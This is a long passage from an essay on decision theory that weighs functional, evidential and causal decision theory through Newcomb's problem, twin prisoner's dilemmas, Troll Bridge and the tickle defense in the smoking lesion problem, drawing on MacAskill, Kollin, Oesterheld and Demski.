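On the usual reading, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. The machines can also be read as running the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact determines which reading is correct. He thinks the same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent, so whether she should one-box or two-box depends on how the simulation is interpreted.

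He adds that, on most theories of physical computation, a process can run many algorithms at once because its states can correspond to computational states in more than one way. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. If she then supposed that the function gave a different output, she would have to suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction, and weigh the economic change when choosing between two boxes.

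The calculators are the weaker part of this argument. Under either reading, both displays depend on the same sum, so a different sum would change both. One commenter on MacAskill's post called the machines isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one, and pointed out that a simulation could output "deux boîtes" instead of "two-box" and work just as well. MacAskill had anticipated this kind of defence, and he believes that the same indeterminacy affects any account of when one algorithm's output depends on another's. The economy example supports him better, because FDT needs a rule that excludes such accidental matches and has none. Demski agreed that a successful theory must exclude them and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

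Demski also thought that he would need facts about computation whether or not he accepted FDT, because he was inclined to think that suffering depends on which computations a brain or machine performs. If it does, we can't know whether a brain or machine suffers without knowing which computations it performs. Rejecting such facts would therefore mean giving up this view of suffering as well as FDT, although that does not show that the facts exist.

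Oesterheld had expressed the same doubt two years before MacAskill. In *Naturalized induction*, posted on LessWrong on 22 September 2017, he suspected that claims about whether a physical process implements an algorithm "can't be objectively true or false", because there seems to be no way to test them. He held this view tentatively and thought the question deserved more work. He raised the difficulty as a problem for EDT and CDT, not as an attack on FDT. He credited most of his views on the subject to discussions with Johannes Treutlein, who linked to a follow-up on Oesterheld's blog in November 2017. Oesterheld was connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose website lists his note *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018), which shows that one simple way of learning from experience leads to EDT.

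### Shared computation and degrees of similarity

Even if the facts about computation exist, FDT must still distinguish correlations that come from a shared function, which it counts, from those that don't. But a physical process can resemble an agent's reasoning to any degree, and a tiny change in resemblance should not greatly change what she ought to do. Someone who accepts these premises will conclude that FDT has no natural place to draw this line.

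MacAskill illustrates this with a physical condition, S, that works like the lesion in the smoking problem. S makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes, since neither effect depends on her decision function. Now suppose that S puts the money there through another agent, who checks people for S and fills the box for those who have it. This agent is a predictor, so FDT's supporters will presumably want to one-box. MacAskill then imagines intermediate cases, such as a predictor who barely understands what she is doing, or a condition that gradually becomes more complex until it resembles a mind. Somewhere in this range, FDT's advice must change abruptly.

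FDT's defenders replied that every theory that maximises expected utility gives advice that changes abruptly. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels will switch as soon as its price rises past the other's, but the switch hardly matters because the hotels are then almost equally good. In MacAskill's sequence, by contrast, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on one side of the line, and one-boxing is worth $979,000 more on the other if the predictor is 99% reliable.

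A better defence is to let the agent be uncertain whether the prediction depends on her function. If she gives this probability q, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by q × $979,000 – (1 – q) × $1,000, which changes smoothly with q and is positive once q exceeds about 0.1%. However, this assumes there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her function. If MacAskill is right that no such fact exists, it is unclear what q measures.

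The same line leads to unwelcome results if the predictor uses crude evidence, such as knowing only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so an FDT agent takes both boxes, and MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictors would be of this sort. Several commenters thought that two-boxing was the right choice here. One pointed out that even an evidential agent might two-box, because an Englishman who knows that the box is always empty for the English gains no further evidence from his own choice. Demski suggested that nationality might also correlate with something in the agent's reasoning, such as a fairy tale that some Scots heard as children. The agent's choice would then have a weak logical connection to the prediction.

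Kollin gives the fullest version of this doubt from the evidential side. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 fundraising post links to his argument, though that doesn't make it the Center's view. He objects to the version of UDT and FDT that uses logical counterfactuals, but not to a version that uses conditional probabilities.

In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players try to follow the same ideal theory, but each has limited computing power and approximates it differently. The graph has a node for the ideal theory, with arrows to two separate nodes for the approximations. Each player controls only her own approximation. If she supposes that it outputs "cooperate", the other player's choice doesn't change, so she defects. For an agent who conditions on her own output, cooperating is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperation, which makes it more likely that the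 other player cooperates too.

Suppose each player follows the ideal theory's recommendation 90% of the time, independently of the other, and initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. The players then act alike with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With the payoffs from the original dilemma, the conditional expected value of cooperating is 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000, and that of defecting is 0.18 × $1,001,000 + 0.82 × $1,000 = $181,000. But if a player supposes that only her own approximation's output changes, the other's probability of cooperating stays fixed, and defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating.

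Soares and Levinstein described an FDT agent who cooperates because her twin runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. Kollin found no explanation of why an approximation would be enough. FDT can accommodate an imperfect copy if the graph contains an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the copy's act. Soares and Fallenstein's graph included such an arrow for an opponent who matches her 80% of the time. Kollin's graph has no such arrow, because the resemblance comes from a common source.

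He considers several ways of restoring cooperation:

- The players might happen to use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this too improbable to matter, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. How improbable is too improbable depends on the payoffs, however. With the million-dollar payoffs, a probability just above 0.1% would make cooperation worthwhile, but with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it would have to exceed 50%.
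- They might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it elsewhere. They would then have to divide simple problems from hard ones in exactly the same way.
- Each might act as though she were the ideal theory, whose output influences every approximation. Kollin argues that each would then expect the other to cooperate, and would defect to take advantage of it.

One commenter objected to the graph, arguing that people add logical nodes to a model because the nodes help predict what happens when they decide, so an agent may draw them however is most useful. A player could then put her decision at a node that both approximations share, but FDT's advice would depend on a choice of model for which the theory has no rule. Kollin concludes only that, other things being equal, conditional probabilities are better for someone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably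 with similar opponents. Even then, the opponents may be too different for their choices to be strongly correlated, in which case evidential agents would defect too.

### Whether CDT is any better off

Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of these doubts by arguing that causal theorists imagine impossible situations too, in which an agent's physical act changes but the output of her decision function doesn't. Schwarz denies this. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing, and he says that several leading formulations of CDT involve nothing impossible.

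Demski also argued that CDT must eventually deal with logical counterfactuals, because "physics is math". A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, and Demski withdrew the argument. His better argument was that causal structure may not always be easier to learn than logical structure. For example, a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers.

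CDT has trouble with deterministic laws of nature. Under such laws, if an agent had acted differently, either the laws would have failed or the distant past would have been different. Suppose she is confident of a deterministic theory and has to bet for or against it at even odds. She should surely bet for it. But suppose she does, and acting differently would have required the laws to fail. Then if she had bet against the theory, it would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is "no fact of the matter" about what an agent should do in two problem cases of this kind.

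CDT's counterfactuals also run into difficulties, though in stranger cases than Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist can't dismiss FDT merely because some of its counterfactuals lack clear truth conditions. An evidential theorist can still raise this objection, because EDT uses neither causal nor logical counterfactuals.

### Finding oneself in a world model

EDT has a different difficulty, which Oesterheld calls naturalized induction. An evidential agent conditions on "I observe x" and "I do a". If she describes the world purely in physical terms, she has to work out which parts of it correspond to her observing x and doing a.

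Oesterheld begins with an easy case in which an agent considers five possible worlds equally likely. The worlds might be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent who observes x. The agent does observe x, so she rules out these three and gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. If the agent who observes x does a in one of them and b in the other, her act is conclusive evidence of which world she is in, so she chooses the act that indicates the world she prefers.

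The example assumes that she can tell which worlds contain an agent observing x. A world of rocks contains none, but a general rule would have to connect physical things such as atoms with mental or computational things such as observations. Rob Bensinger of MIRI called this "building phenomenological bridges". Oesterheld doubted that anyone could do it, for the same reason that later troubled MacAskill, and used two examples to test how much depends on it.

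In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates one unit of utility, and agent 2's destroys 50. Agent 1 knows that she is agent 1. If she is a causal agent, she presses if she is sure that agent 2 is not her, and refrains if she might also be agent 2. An evidential agent doesn't have to decide whether agent 2 counts as her. If the two choices are strongly correlated, she refrains either way, because pressing would be evidence that agent 2 presses too, for a total of 1 – 50 = –49.

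In One Button Per World, the agents live in two different possible worlds, only one of which is real. The button creates one unit in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is you. If the agent in world 2 would also be you, both worlds remain possible. At equal probabilities, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 – 0.5 × 50 = –24.5, so an evidential agent refrains. If the agent in world 2 would not be you, your own observations rule that world out and pressing is worth 1, so she presses. Her choice depends entirely on whether a similar being counts as the same agent.

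An agent could count a process as herself if its outputs match hers. Oesterheld objected that two processes can match in their outputs and differ in everything else, as merge sort and insertion sort do when they put a list into the same order. Under his other proposal, the agent doesn't have to find herself in any world. She pretends to be an imaginary, non-physical copy of herself, a "logical zombie", that accompanies every possible world, and she judges each act by how the copy's choice correlates with events there. But she also never learns from the fact that she exists, so in One Button Per World she refuses to press the button even if world 2 obviously contains nobody like her. Oesterheld called the theory elegant but was not sure what to make of it.

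A commenter argued that if there is no fact about whether an algorithm exists in the world, there is no fact about whether agents exist, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld agreed that the problem implied "some amount of decision theory relativism". He suggested that decision theories may be like ultimate goals, which people start from and cannot justify. The commenter answered that a starting point can be right or wrong even if nobody can prove it.

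Oesterheld thought that logical decision theories avoid the problem of naturalized induction, because an agent who identifies with an abstract algorithm doesn't need to find herself in the world. This is true of his own evidential variant, which needs only correlations, but less clear for the version of FDT with a causal-style graph. That graph still needs arrows from the agent's algorithm to the physical systems that run it, and MacAskill's question about interpretation applies to every arrow.

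EDT's difficulty is therefore real but less severe than FDT's. Defenders of EDT can't use the indeterminacy of "same algorithm" as a decisive objection to FDT, since an EDT agent's choice in One Button Per World depends on a similar indeterminacy. But such cases require possible worlds in which it is doubtful whether anyone is the agent. In ordinary decisions, an EDT agent can usually tell which act is hers. She can then treat copies, foreign notation and rough approximations as evidence of varying strength, without deciding which of them run her algorithm. An FDT agent has to represent all these dependencies in her graph, and she still needs logical counterfactuals.

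## Using conditional probabilities instead of logical counterfactuals

An agent who is still deliberating does not know what her decision function will output. Under EDT, she can ask what to expect if it outputs "one-box" or "two-box". If A is the statement that the function gives a particular output and B is a possible outcome, the answer is the conditional probability P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which is defined whenever P(A) is above zero. A may be mathematically false, as long as she does not know this yet.

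Someone who has not worked out 6288 + 1048 can reason in this way about the calculators in Paris and Tokyo. If the Paris calculator shows 7336, she expects the Tokyo one to show 7336 too, and the same goes for 7346. A working calculator cannot show 7346, but she doesn't need to decide what the world would be like if arithmetic were different. An agent who faces her twin can likewise treat her own output as evidence about the twin's.

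An agent can adopt this method and keep the rest of FDT. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin distinguishes two versions of updateless decision theory. Both choose a policy, π, which assigns an act to every possible observation. If POL stands for the policy that the agent's algorithm outputs, she picks the π that maximises one of these quantities:

- Updateless EDT: E(V | POL = π)
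- Updateless (logically) causal decision theory: E(V | do(POL = π))

She then takes the action that π prescribes for her observation. Neither formula conditions on that observation, because both versions are updateless. The evidential formula requires only joint probabilities for policies and outcomes, while the causal one, which corresponds to FDT's usual formulation, also requires a graph of logical dependence.

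### Betting on one's own predictions

Caspar Oesterheld gave two arguments in 2017 for relying on conditional probabilities. In *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, he asked whether causal theorists, and many other non-evidential theorists, believe the probabilities that a Newcomb-like problem gives them. Let the acts be a1 (one-boxing) and a2 (two-boxing), and the states s1 (box B is full) and s2 (it is empty). His argument runs roughly as follows:

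1. In either state, a2 pays more than a1.
2. The act does not affect the state, but a1 is evidence for s1, and a1 in s1 pays more than a2 in s2.
3. If these differences are large enough, a1 has the higher conditional expected value even though a2 pays more in each state.
4. Suppose that an agent has done a2 and has not yet seen the state. Either she would bet on s1 at the odds that P(s1 given a2) implies, or she would not.
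5. If she would not, she is acting on a prediction other than her stated conditional probability. Her dispute with the evidential agent is then partly about what to expect, not only about how to choose.

If a ticket pays $1,000,000 when box B is full, a two-boxer facing a 99% reliable predictor should value it at $10,000. If she would pay $500,000 for it, she does not believe that the predictor is 99% reliable about her.

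Oesterheld had once assumed that causal theorists would bet at the stated odds. He began to doubt it partly because Pearl presents his "do" calculus as the correct way to predict what follows from an act, and partly because of intuitions about medical cases. Some critics say that an evidential agent should avoid the doctor, because people who visit doctors are more often ill. Oesterheld suspected that these critics would not think themselves more likely to be ill once they were in the waiting room. The correlation may describe people who go to the doctor for ordinary reasons, and the critics may sense that it does not apply to their own visits. He thought this would also explain why people are more open to EDT's advice in cases such as Psychopath Button, where the correlation is harder to explain away.

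A commenter objected that the point of causal inference is to describe how P(s given do(a)) differs from P(s given a), so a difference between the two is not a sign of confusion. Another commenter accepted the betting test but thought most people should take both boxes, because choosing one box would not make them more convinced that the million is there.

The test does not refute a causal theorist who bets at the conditional odds and two-boxes anyway. She expects to find box B empty and says that she could not have changed that. Nor does it refute a functional theorist who smokes in the lesion problem while expecting bad news about her health. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski of MIRI makes the stronger claim that he can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. If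 he is right, both theorists are exposed to such a loss because they bet at one set of odds and choose by another.

### Outcomes that cannot happen

Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, started from the complaint that scholars disagree even about the basics of Newcomb's problem. The principle he proposed is that an outcome known to be impossible should not affect a choice. *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem*, a LessWrong post with a similar argument, draws the payoffs for a perfect predictor like this:

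| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | $1,000,000 | Not possible |
| **Two-box** | Not possible | $1,000 |

Applied to this table, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent knows that the predictor never errs, so she knows that two of the four combinations cannot occur.
2. Outcomes that she knows to be impossible should not affect her choice.
3. The case for two-boxing depends on them, because it compares $1,000,000 with the impossible $1,001,000, and $1,000 with the impossible $0.
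4. Without them, she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she should take one box.

Changing an impossible payoff can change what the causal agent chooses. Suppose that anyone who took both boxes while box B was full would lose $1,000,000. With a perfect predictor, this would never happen. But a causal agent who gives box B more than about a 0.05% chance of being full now takes only box B, to avoid a loss that she knows will not occur.

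A causal theorist can reject step 2. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* sets out causal decision theory using what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which describe how the things an agent cares about depend on her acts. "Box B is full" is such a hypothesis, and it implies that two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. The causal theorist can think this implication is true and relevant even if she is certain that nobody will collect that amount.

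The principle gives no reason to prefer EDT to FDT in Newcomb's problem, since an FDT agent also ignores the two impossible combinations. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar complaint about CDT when they objected to imagining identical programs with different outputs. EDT and FDT differ only when something other than the agent's function guarantees the correlation. If a lesion always caused both smoking and cancer, and nothing else caused either, an FDT agent would still consider the impossible outcome of smoking without getting cancer.

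The principle also needs a limit. A commenter on the LessWrong post paraphrased an example from the writer Gary Drescher. A rational pedestrian knows that she never steps in front of cars, infers that being hit is impossible, and concludes that it is safe to cross. Her mistake is to call an outcome impossible just because she will not do the act that leads to it. An evidential theorist can restrict the principle to outcomes that are impossible given the act. This still excludes two-boxing with a full box, but not stepping out and being hit. However, if the pedestrian is certain that she will not step out, her probabilities conditional on stepping out are undefined.

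### Twins who approximate the same theory

In Kollin's twin prisoner's dilemma, the players approximate the same ideal theory separately, so their outputs are correlated but neither controls the other's. Suppose that a player gets 4 if she alone defects, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and q the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Then:

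- Cooperating is worth 3p.
- Defecting is worth 4q + 1 × (1 – q) = 1 + 3q.

Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 1 + 3q, so p must exceed q by more than one third. If she intervenes on her own output without influencing the other player, p and q are equal, and defecting is worth exactly 1 more, however similar the players are.

Conditioning favours cooperation only if the agents are similar enough, and the similarity required depends on how well they approximate the ideal theory. As before, we assume that each agent follows the theory with the same reliability, independently of the other, and initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act.

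| Reliability of each player | p | q | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 2.125 |

The switch comes at a reliability of about 79%. The result also depends on how much a player already knows. Suppose both players are 90% reliable, but one is 95% sure the ideal theory recommends cooperation. If she then defects, she will think it more likely that she made an error than that the theory recommends defection. Here p is about 0.90 and q about 0.64, so the gap is only 0.25 and she does better by defecting. Her knowledge of the theory partly screens off her act from the other player's. Kollin states that the argument requires no such screening off, and the example shows that this condition is hard to meet. In this model, players cooperate only while they remain fairly unsure what the ideal theory recommends.

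Kollin credits Lukas Finnveden with proposing that each player choose as though she were the ideal theory. She can do this without computing the theory's advice, because she knows that both players' approximations derive from the theory. If her opponent follows the theory 90% of the time, "cooperate" would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and "defect" would be worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.

Kollin doubts that this works. If a player has no real influence on the other player, she is only pretending that she does, and it is unclear why she should not defect. If both players reason this way, each defects to exploit the other, and both get 1. Kollin is unsure how to formalize this kind of approximation and allows that a formalization might settle whether the influence is real. The reply is therefore weaker than the basic calculation, which does not depend on it.

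Kollin compares the FDT agent with a causal agent who counts any exact physical duplicate as herself. The causal agent would cooperate with a perfect copy, but not if their rooms differed slightly in colour, because she would then count the copy as someone else. FDT requires the same algorithm instead of an exact physical match, which is easier to satisfy but still all or nothing.

Several of Kollin's caveats concern the evidential side:

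- Two agents with little computing power may approximate updateless EDT so badly that they overlook their correlation. Tracking only causal effects is cheaper and often gives nearly the same answers, so a weak evidential agent may behave like a causal one.
- The agents may start from simple principles and grow towards an ideal theory, without having one to copy. Their developers might choose slightly different principles, and the correlation could then be too weak for either version of the theory to produce cooperation.
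- Most real games are asymmetric. Ideal agents can restore symmetry by choosing a policy before they know which side they will play, but this is harder for approximators of either kind.

Kollin also hesitates to extend the argument to Newcomb's problem. An agent following functional decision theory might two-box against a predictor who is merely a good psychologist. But if the predictor approximates the agent's own approximation, the prediction depends on the agent's output and she one-boxes. Kollin is more interested in prisoner's dilemmas because they resemble ECL, for which Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* relies on correlations between agents who think alike but aren't copies.

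None of this proves that updateless EDT is correct. Kollin says that each theory is correct by its own standard, and assumes that a reasonable agent cooperates with a similar opponent. A defender of functional decision theory who does not share that assumption can accept the calculation and still defect.

### Acts that the agent is certain not to take

EDT assigns no expected value to an act with a probability of zero, because the agent cannot condition on it. She cannot simply rank the act last, since she may be certain that she will reject it only because she has always done so. If she is certain that she will take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill, she has no expected value for taking the $10, so she cannot use one to see that it would be better. A probability just above zero is not much better, because she rarely performs such an act and so rarely learns what it leads to.

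In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski describes a family of remedies:

- If the agent can prove that she will not do an act, she does it. This is the chicken rule from the five-and-ten problem.
- If she gives an act a probability of zero, she does it.
- If she gives an act a probability below some small number ε, she does it.
- With probability ε, she picks an act at random.

The rules based on zero probability guarantee that every conditional probability is defined if the agent's beliefs are consistent. The rules with ε also give her some experience of every act. But Demski points out in his later post that an agent who keeps exploring at random will eventually press a button that destroys the world, so he would rather have her experiment only when she expects the information to be worth the risk.

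Random exploration can also remove the correlations that evidential cooperation needs. If a coin makes an agent cooperate, her cooperation is no evidence of what a twin who tosses a separate coin will do. An agent who learned about cooperation only from such rounds would conclude that her choice and her twin's are unrelated, and defect.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is the most difficult case for conditioning, and it exploits the rule for acts of probability zero. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on her side. If she crosses for a "dumb reason", such as a flaw in her own logic, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets –10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the story came from a colleague named Tsvi. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, contains the same problem without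 the story. There the agent gets 10 for one act if PA (Peano arithmetic) is consistent and 0 if it is not, and 5 for doing anything else.

In the simplest version, the agent acts only on proofs in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if she crosses and PA is inconsistent. She does not cross. Demski finds that understandable, since she cannot prove that her own logic is consistent, but he is troubled that she becomes certain the bridge would explode if she crossed.

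In the Troll Bridge problem, Löb's theorem still defeats agents who use probabilities, even though such agents ought to be able to take a small risk. They do escape some of the theorem's other difficulties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem makes it hard for agents who need proofs to preserve their own properties over time, but not for agents who use probabilities.

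The agent in this version gives probability 1 to anything PA proves and probability 0 to anything it refutes. She follows these rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, do the act with the higher conditional expected value. In a tie, do not cross.

The troll blows up the bridge if she crosses because of rule 1. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, her payoff is –10". The argument then goes as follows:

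1. Suppose that PA proves T, and that the agent crosses.
2. Her code allows this only if P(cross) was zero or crossing had the higher conditional expected value.
3. Crossing did not have the higher value. She is certain of T because PA proves it, so conditional on crossing she expects –10, which is worse than 0.
4. She must therefore have crossed because of rule 1. The troll blows up the bridge, and her payoff is –10.
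5. So if PA proves T, then T is true. As in the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove this conditional itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves T.
7. The agent is certain of T, expects –10 from crossing, and stays where she is.

T is true only because she never crosses, just as the conditional about the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem is true only because the agent never takes that bill. Here, the rule that was meant to block such proofs makes one possible. If her logic is consistent, she does not cross, so she crosses only in scenarios where her logic is inconsistent and rule 1 makes her cross. These scenarios may be extremely improbable, but conditioning on crossing excludes all others.

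She would give up a gain of 10 however small the loss from the explosion, even if it were only 0.000001. She only has to find this proof and respect it, and doesn't need to know every theorem in advance. Demski says that an agent who uses logical induction and sometimes explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when she discovers the proof.

He calls the case "the real smoking lesion". A hidden fault would both make the agent cross and cause the harm, so she treats crossing as a symptom of the fault. Demski has defended EDT against similar objections elsewhere, but he says those defenses do not work here. Kollin is unsure what lesson to draw from the case.

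### Replies to Troll Bridge

Some of Demski's commenters defended the agent. One thought her reasoning was sane because she would cross only if she had proved that crossing is a good idea. She would then have proved her own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that exposing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She then reflects that only poor players expose their queens, so she expects to bungle the remaining moves and rejects the winning line. Demski later conceded that her reasoning might be sound if she had independent evidence that she was playing badly that day. It is circular if she thinks the move is foolish only because she would play badly after it, and thinks she would play badly only because the move is foolish. The defense is plausible for the agent who acts only on proofs, because her inability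 to prove that crossing is safe gives her an independent reason not to cross, but an agent who weighs probabilities has no such reason.

Another commenter argued that the agent's conditional probabilities are correct for an onlooker, since anyone who knows her code and sees her step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that she should not use them to decide. Demski agreed. In taking this position, they conceded the main point to EDT's critics, who hold that predicting an act and choosing it require different suppositions.

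One could also object that the troll is unfair. A commenter adapted the proof to agents who use any kind of counterfactual, by having the troll punish everyone who crosses when PA proves that crossing ends badly. Demski replied that treating this as crossing for a bad reason already assumes that agents should judge acts by such proofs. He thinks a fair troll punishes only reasoning that supporters of the theory being tested would themselves call bad. Evidential theorists would presumably agree that P(cross) = 0 is a bad reason to cross, so his troll meets that standard.

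The agent could avoid the trap by giving proofs slightly less than full weight, or by stopping her reasoning before she finds the proof. Demski considers the first option unprincipled. Respecting logic more closely generally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make her choices much worse.

His own proposal keeps counterfactual and conditional expectations equal in practice without calculating one from the other. Suppose that the agent chooses by her counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proves T, her conditional expectation for crossing falls to –10, but her counterfactual expectation need not change, so she crosses for an ordinary reason and gets 10. Step 4 of the argument therefore fails, and T can no longer be proved using Löb's theorem. Without that proof, her conditional expectation for crossing can also remain at 10. The two expectations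 are equal in reality and differ only under the supposition that PA proves T, so the Dutch book does not apply.

Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for counterfactuals in general. He argued that they can be subjective, like probabilities, and need to satisfy only a few coherence rules. For example, if the agent takes an action, whatever she believed would follow from it must be true. Demski thinks these rules are too permissive because they allow an agent to two-box. He wants additional rules that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional expectations as the agent learns, without forcing her to accept every proof about what she will do. As of 2021, he had not constructed a theory with these properties.

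So far, an evidential agent that fully respects logic has no way to cross the bridge. FDT's supporters can say that a suitable logical counterfactual would let their agent cross, but they have not defined one. Eisenstat's example was originally a counterexample to a proposed definition based on proof length, so it also limits which definitions they can use.

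## The tickle defense in the smoking lesion problem

Troll Bridge is a recent, technical difficulty for EDT. A much older objection is that an evidential agent would refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, even though smoking is harmless there.

### The charge against EDT

Yudkowsky made this objection with chewing gum instead of cigarettes, because readers know that real smoking causes cancer and may judge the example by what they know. In his version, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. The gum itself is protective:

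| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the gene** | 89% die | 99% die |
| **Lacks the gene** | 8% die | 11% die |

(The two studies' figures are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%.) Chewing lowers the risk for everyone, but a friend who heard that you had decided to chew would be alarmed, because your decision suggests that you have the gene. An evidential agent chooses the act she would be happiest to hear she had chosen, so it seems she must avoid gum.

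If g stands for having or lacking the gene, the two theories calculate the risk from chewing as follows:

- EDT: Σ P(g given chewing) × P(abscess given chewing and g)
- CDT: Σ P(g) × P(abscess given chewing and g)

Each sum runs over the two possible values of g. Only the evidential agent revises her probability of having the gene in light of her decision.

In the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Newcomb's problem alone might lead us to conclude that EDT is correct, and they use the smoking lesion to show that it isn't. They argue that an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about something she cannot change. David Lewis called this "managing the news".

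### Eells's defense

The philosopher Ellery Eells answered the charge in 1982. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the assumption on which his answer rests. Eells assumed that a common cause makes a rational person act by giving him beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best, and that the person believes this is how the cause works. Applied to the lesion, the defense has these steps:

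1. The lesion leads a rational agent to smoke only through her beliefs and desires, such as an urge to smoke.
2. She believes that the lesion works in this way.
3. She knows what she believes and desires.
4. Her urge has therefore already told her whatever her smoking could tell her about the lesion.
5. Since smoking brings no further bad news and she would enjoy it, she smokes.

Philosophers call the inner sign a "tickle". If S is the state she cares about, A is her act and T is the tickle, then T screens off A from S when

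P(S given A and T) = P(S given T)

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who notices that she wants grapes has reason to worry, but she may as well eat them, because eating grapes doesn't cause the fires.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. The urge to smoke occurs in 90% of carriers and 10% of others. Of the people with the urge, 80% smoke, and so do 10% of the people without it. Cancer strikes 80% of carriers and 5% of others, whether or not they smoke. In a population of 10,000, this gives the following groups:

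| | Carriers | Others | Cancer cases | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urge, smokes** | 1,440 | 640 | 1,184 | 57% |
| **Urge, abstains** | 360 | 160 | 296 | 57% |
| **No urge, smokes** | 20 | 720 | 52 | 7% |
| **No urge, abstains** | 180 | 6,480 | 468 | 7% |

Of the 2,820 smokers, 1,236 (about 44%) get cancer, as do 764 (about 11%) of the 7,180 abstainers. With the payoffs from the FDT paper ($1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for escaping cancer), an agent who knows only these two rates expects about $563,000 if she smokes and $894,000 if she abstains, so she abstains.

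But abstainers are healthier only because most of them, 6,660 of 7,180, never had the urge. An agent who feels the urge belongs in one of the first two rows, where the rate is about 57% whether or not she smokes. She expects about $432,000 from smoking and $431,000 from abstaining, so she smokes. Abstaining to get better news would only move her from the first row to the second.

Abstaining from smoking is therefore evidence that one lacks the lesion if the reason is dislike of tobacco, but not if the reason is fear of the lesion. Caspar Oesterheld made a similar point about people who avoid the doctor.

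### How later evidential theorists used the argument

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has received a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund, adopted the defense in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on the book's fourth chapter, explains that the defense starts with the question of how the gene is supposed to cause smoking. Ahmed thought the gene most plausibly affects the agent's desires, much as smoking itself is thought to increase the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway.

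He argued from the premises that the harmful condition leads to the act only through the beliefs and desires the agent has before she decides, and that she knows these well enough to learn nothing more about them from her act. If both are true, EDT and CDT give the same advice. He also calculated how confident she must be in such premises for the argument to work.

Ahmed did not think the defense applied to every Newcomb-like problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players may resemble each other in how they reason or carry out decisions, as well as in what they want. If they do, a player who knows her own desires still learns something about the other player from her own choice. With the million-dollar payoffs, she should cooperate if she thinks they are more than 50.05% likely to choose alike, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

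Paul Almond, who also defended EDT, put the argument in terms of "evidential power", which an act loses once the agent knows what it would have indicated. Johannes Treutlein and Oesterheld gave a more general version in 2018. They wrote that something can influence a rational agent's act by changing her beliefs, her desires or her decision algorithm. An evidential agent knows her beliefs and desires well enough that her act gives her no further evidence about them. They concluded that a problem is incoherent if the common cause works only through beliefs or desires, because the agent is then assumed to accept a correlation that she would not accept in a realistic version of the case. This argument does not cover causes that change her decision algorithm.

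The defense makes it hard to construct counterexamples to EDT. *Is EDT correct*, a question posted on an online forum, asks whether EDT makes any wrong decisions once we allow for tickles. The writer tried a case in which one physical law influences both how many planets exist and whether the agent chews gum, but thought the tickle defense answered it too.

### Agents who do not know what they want

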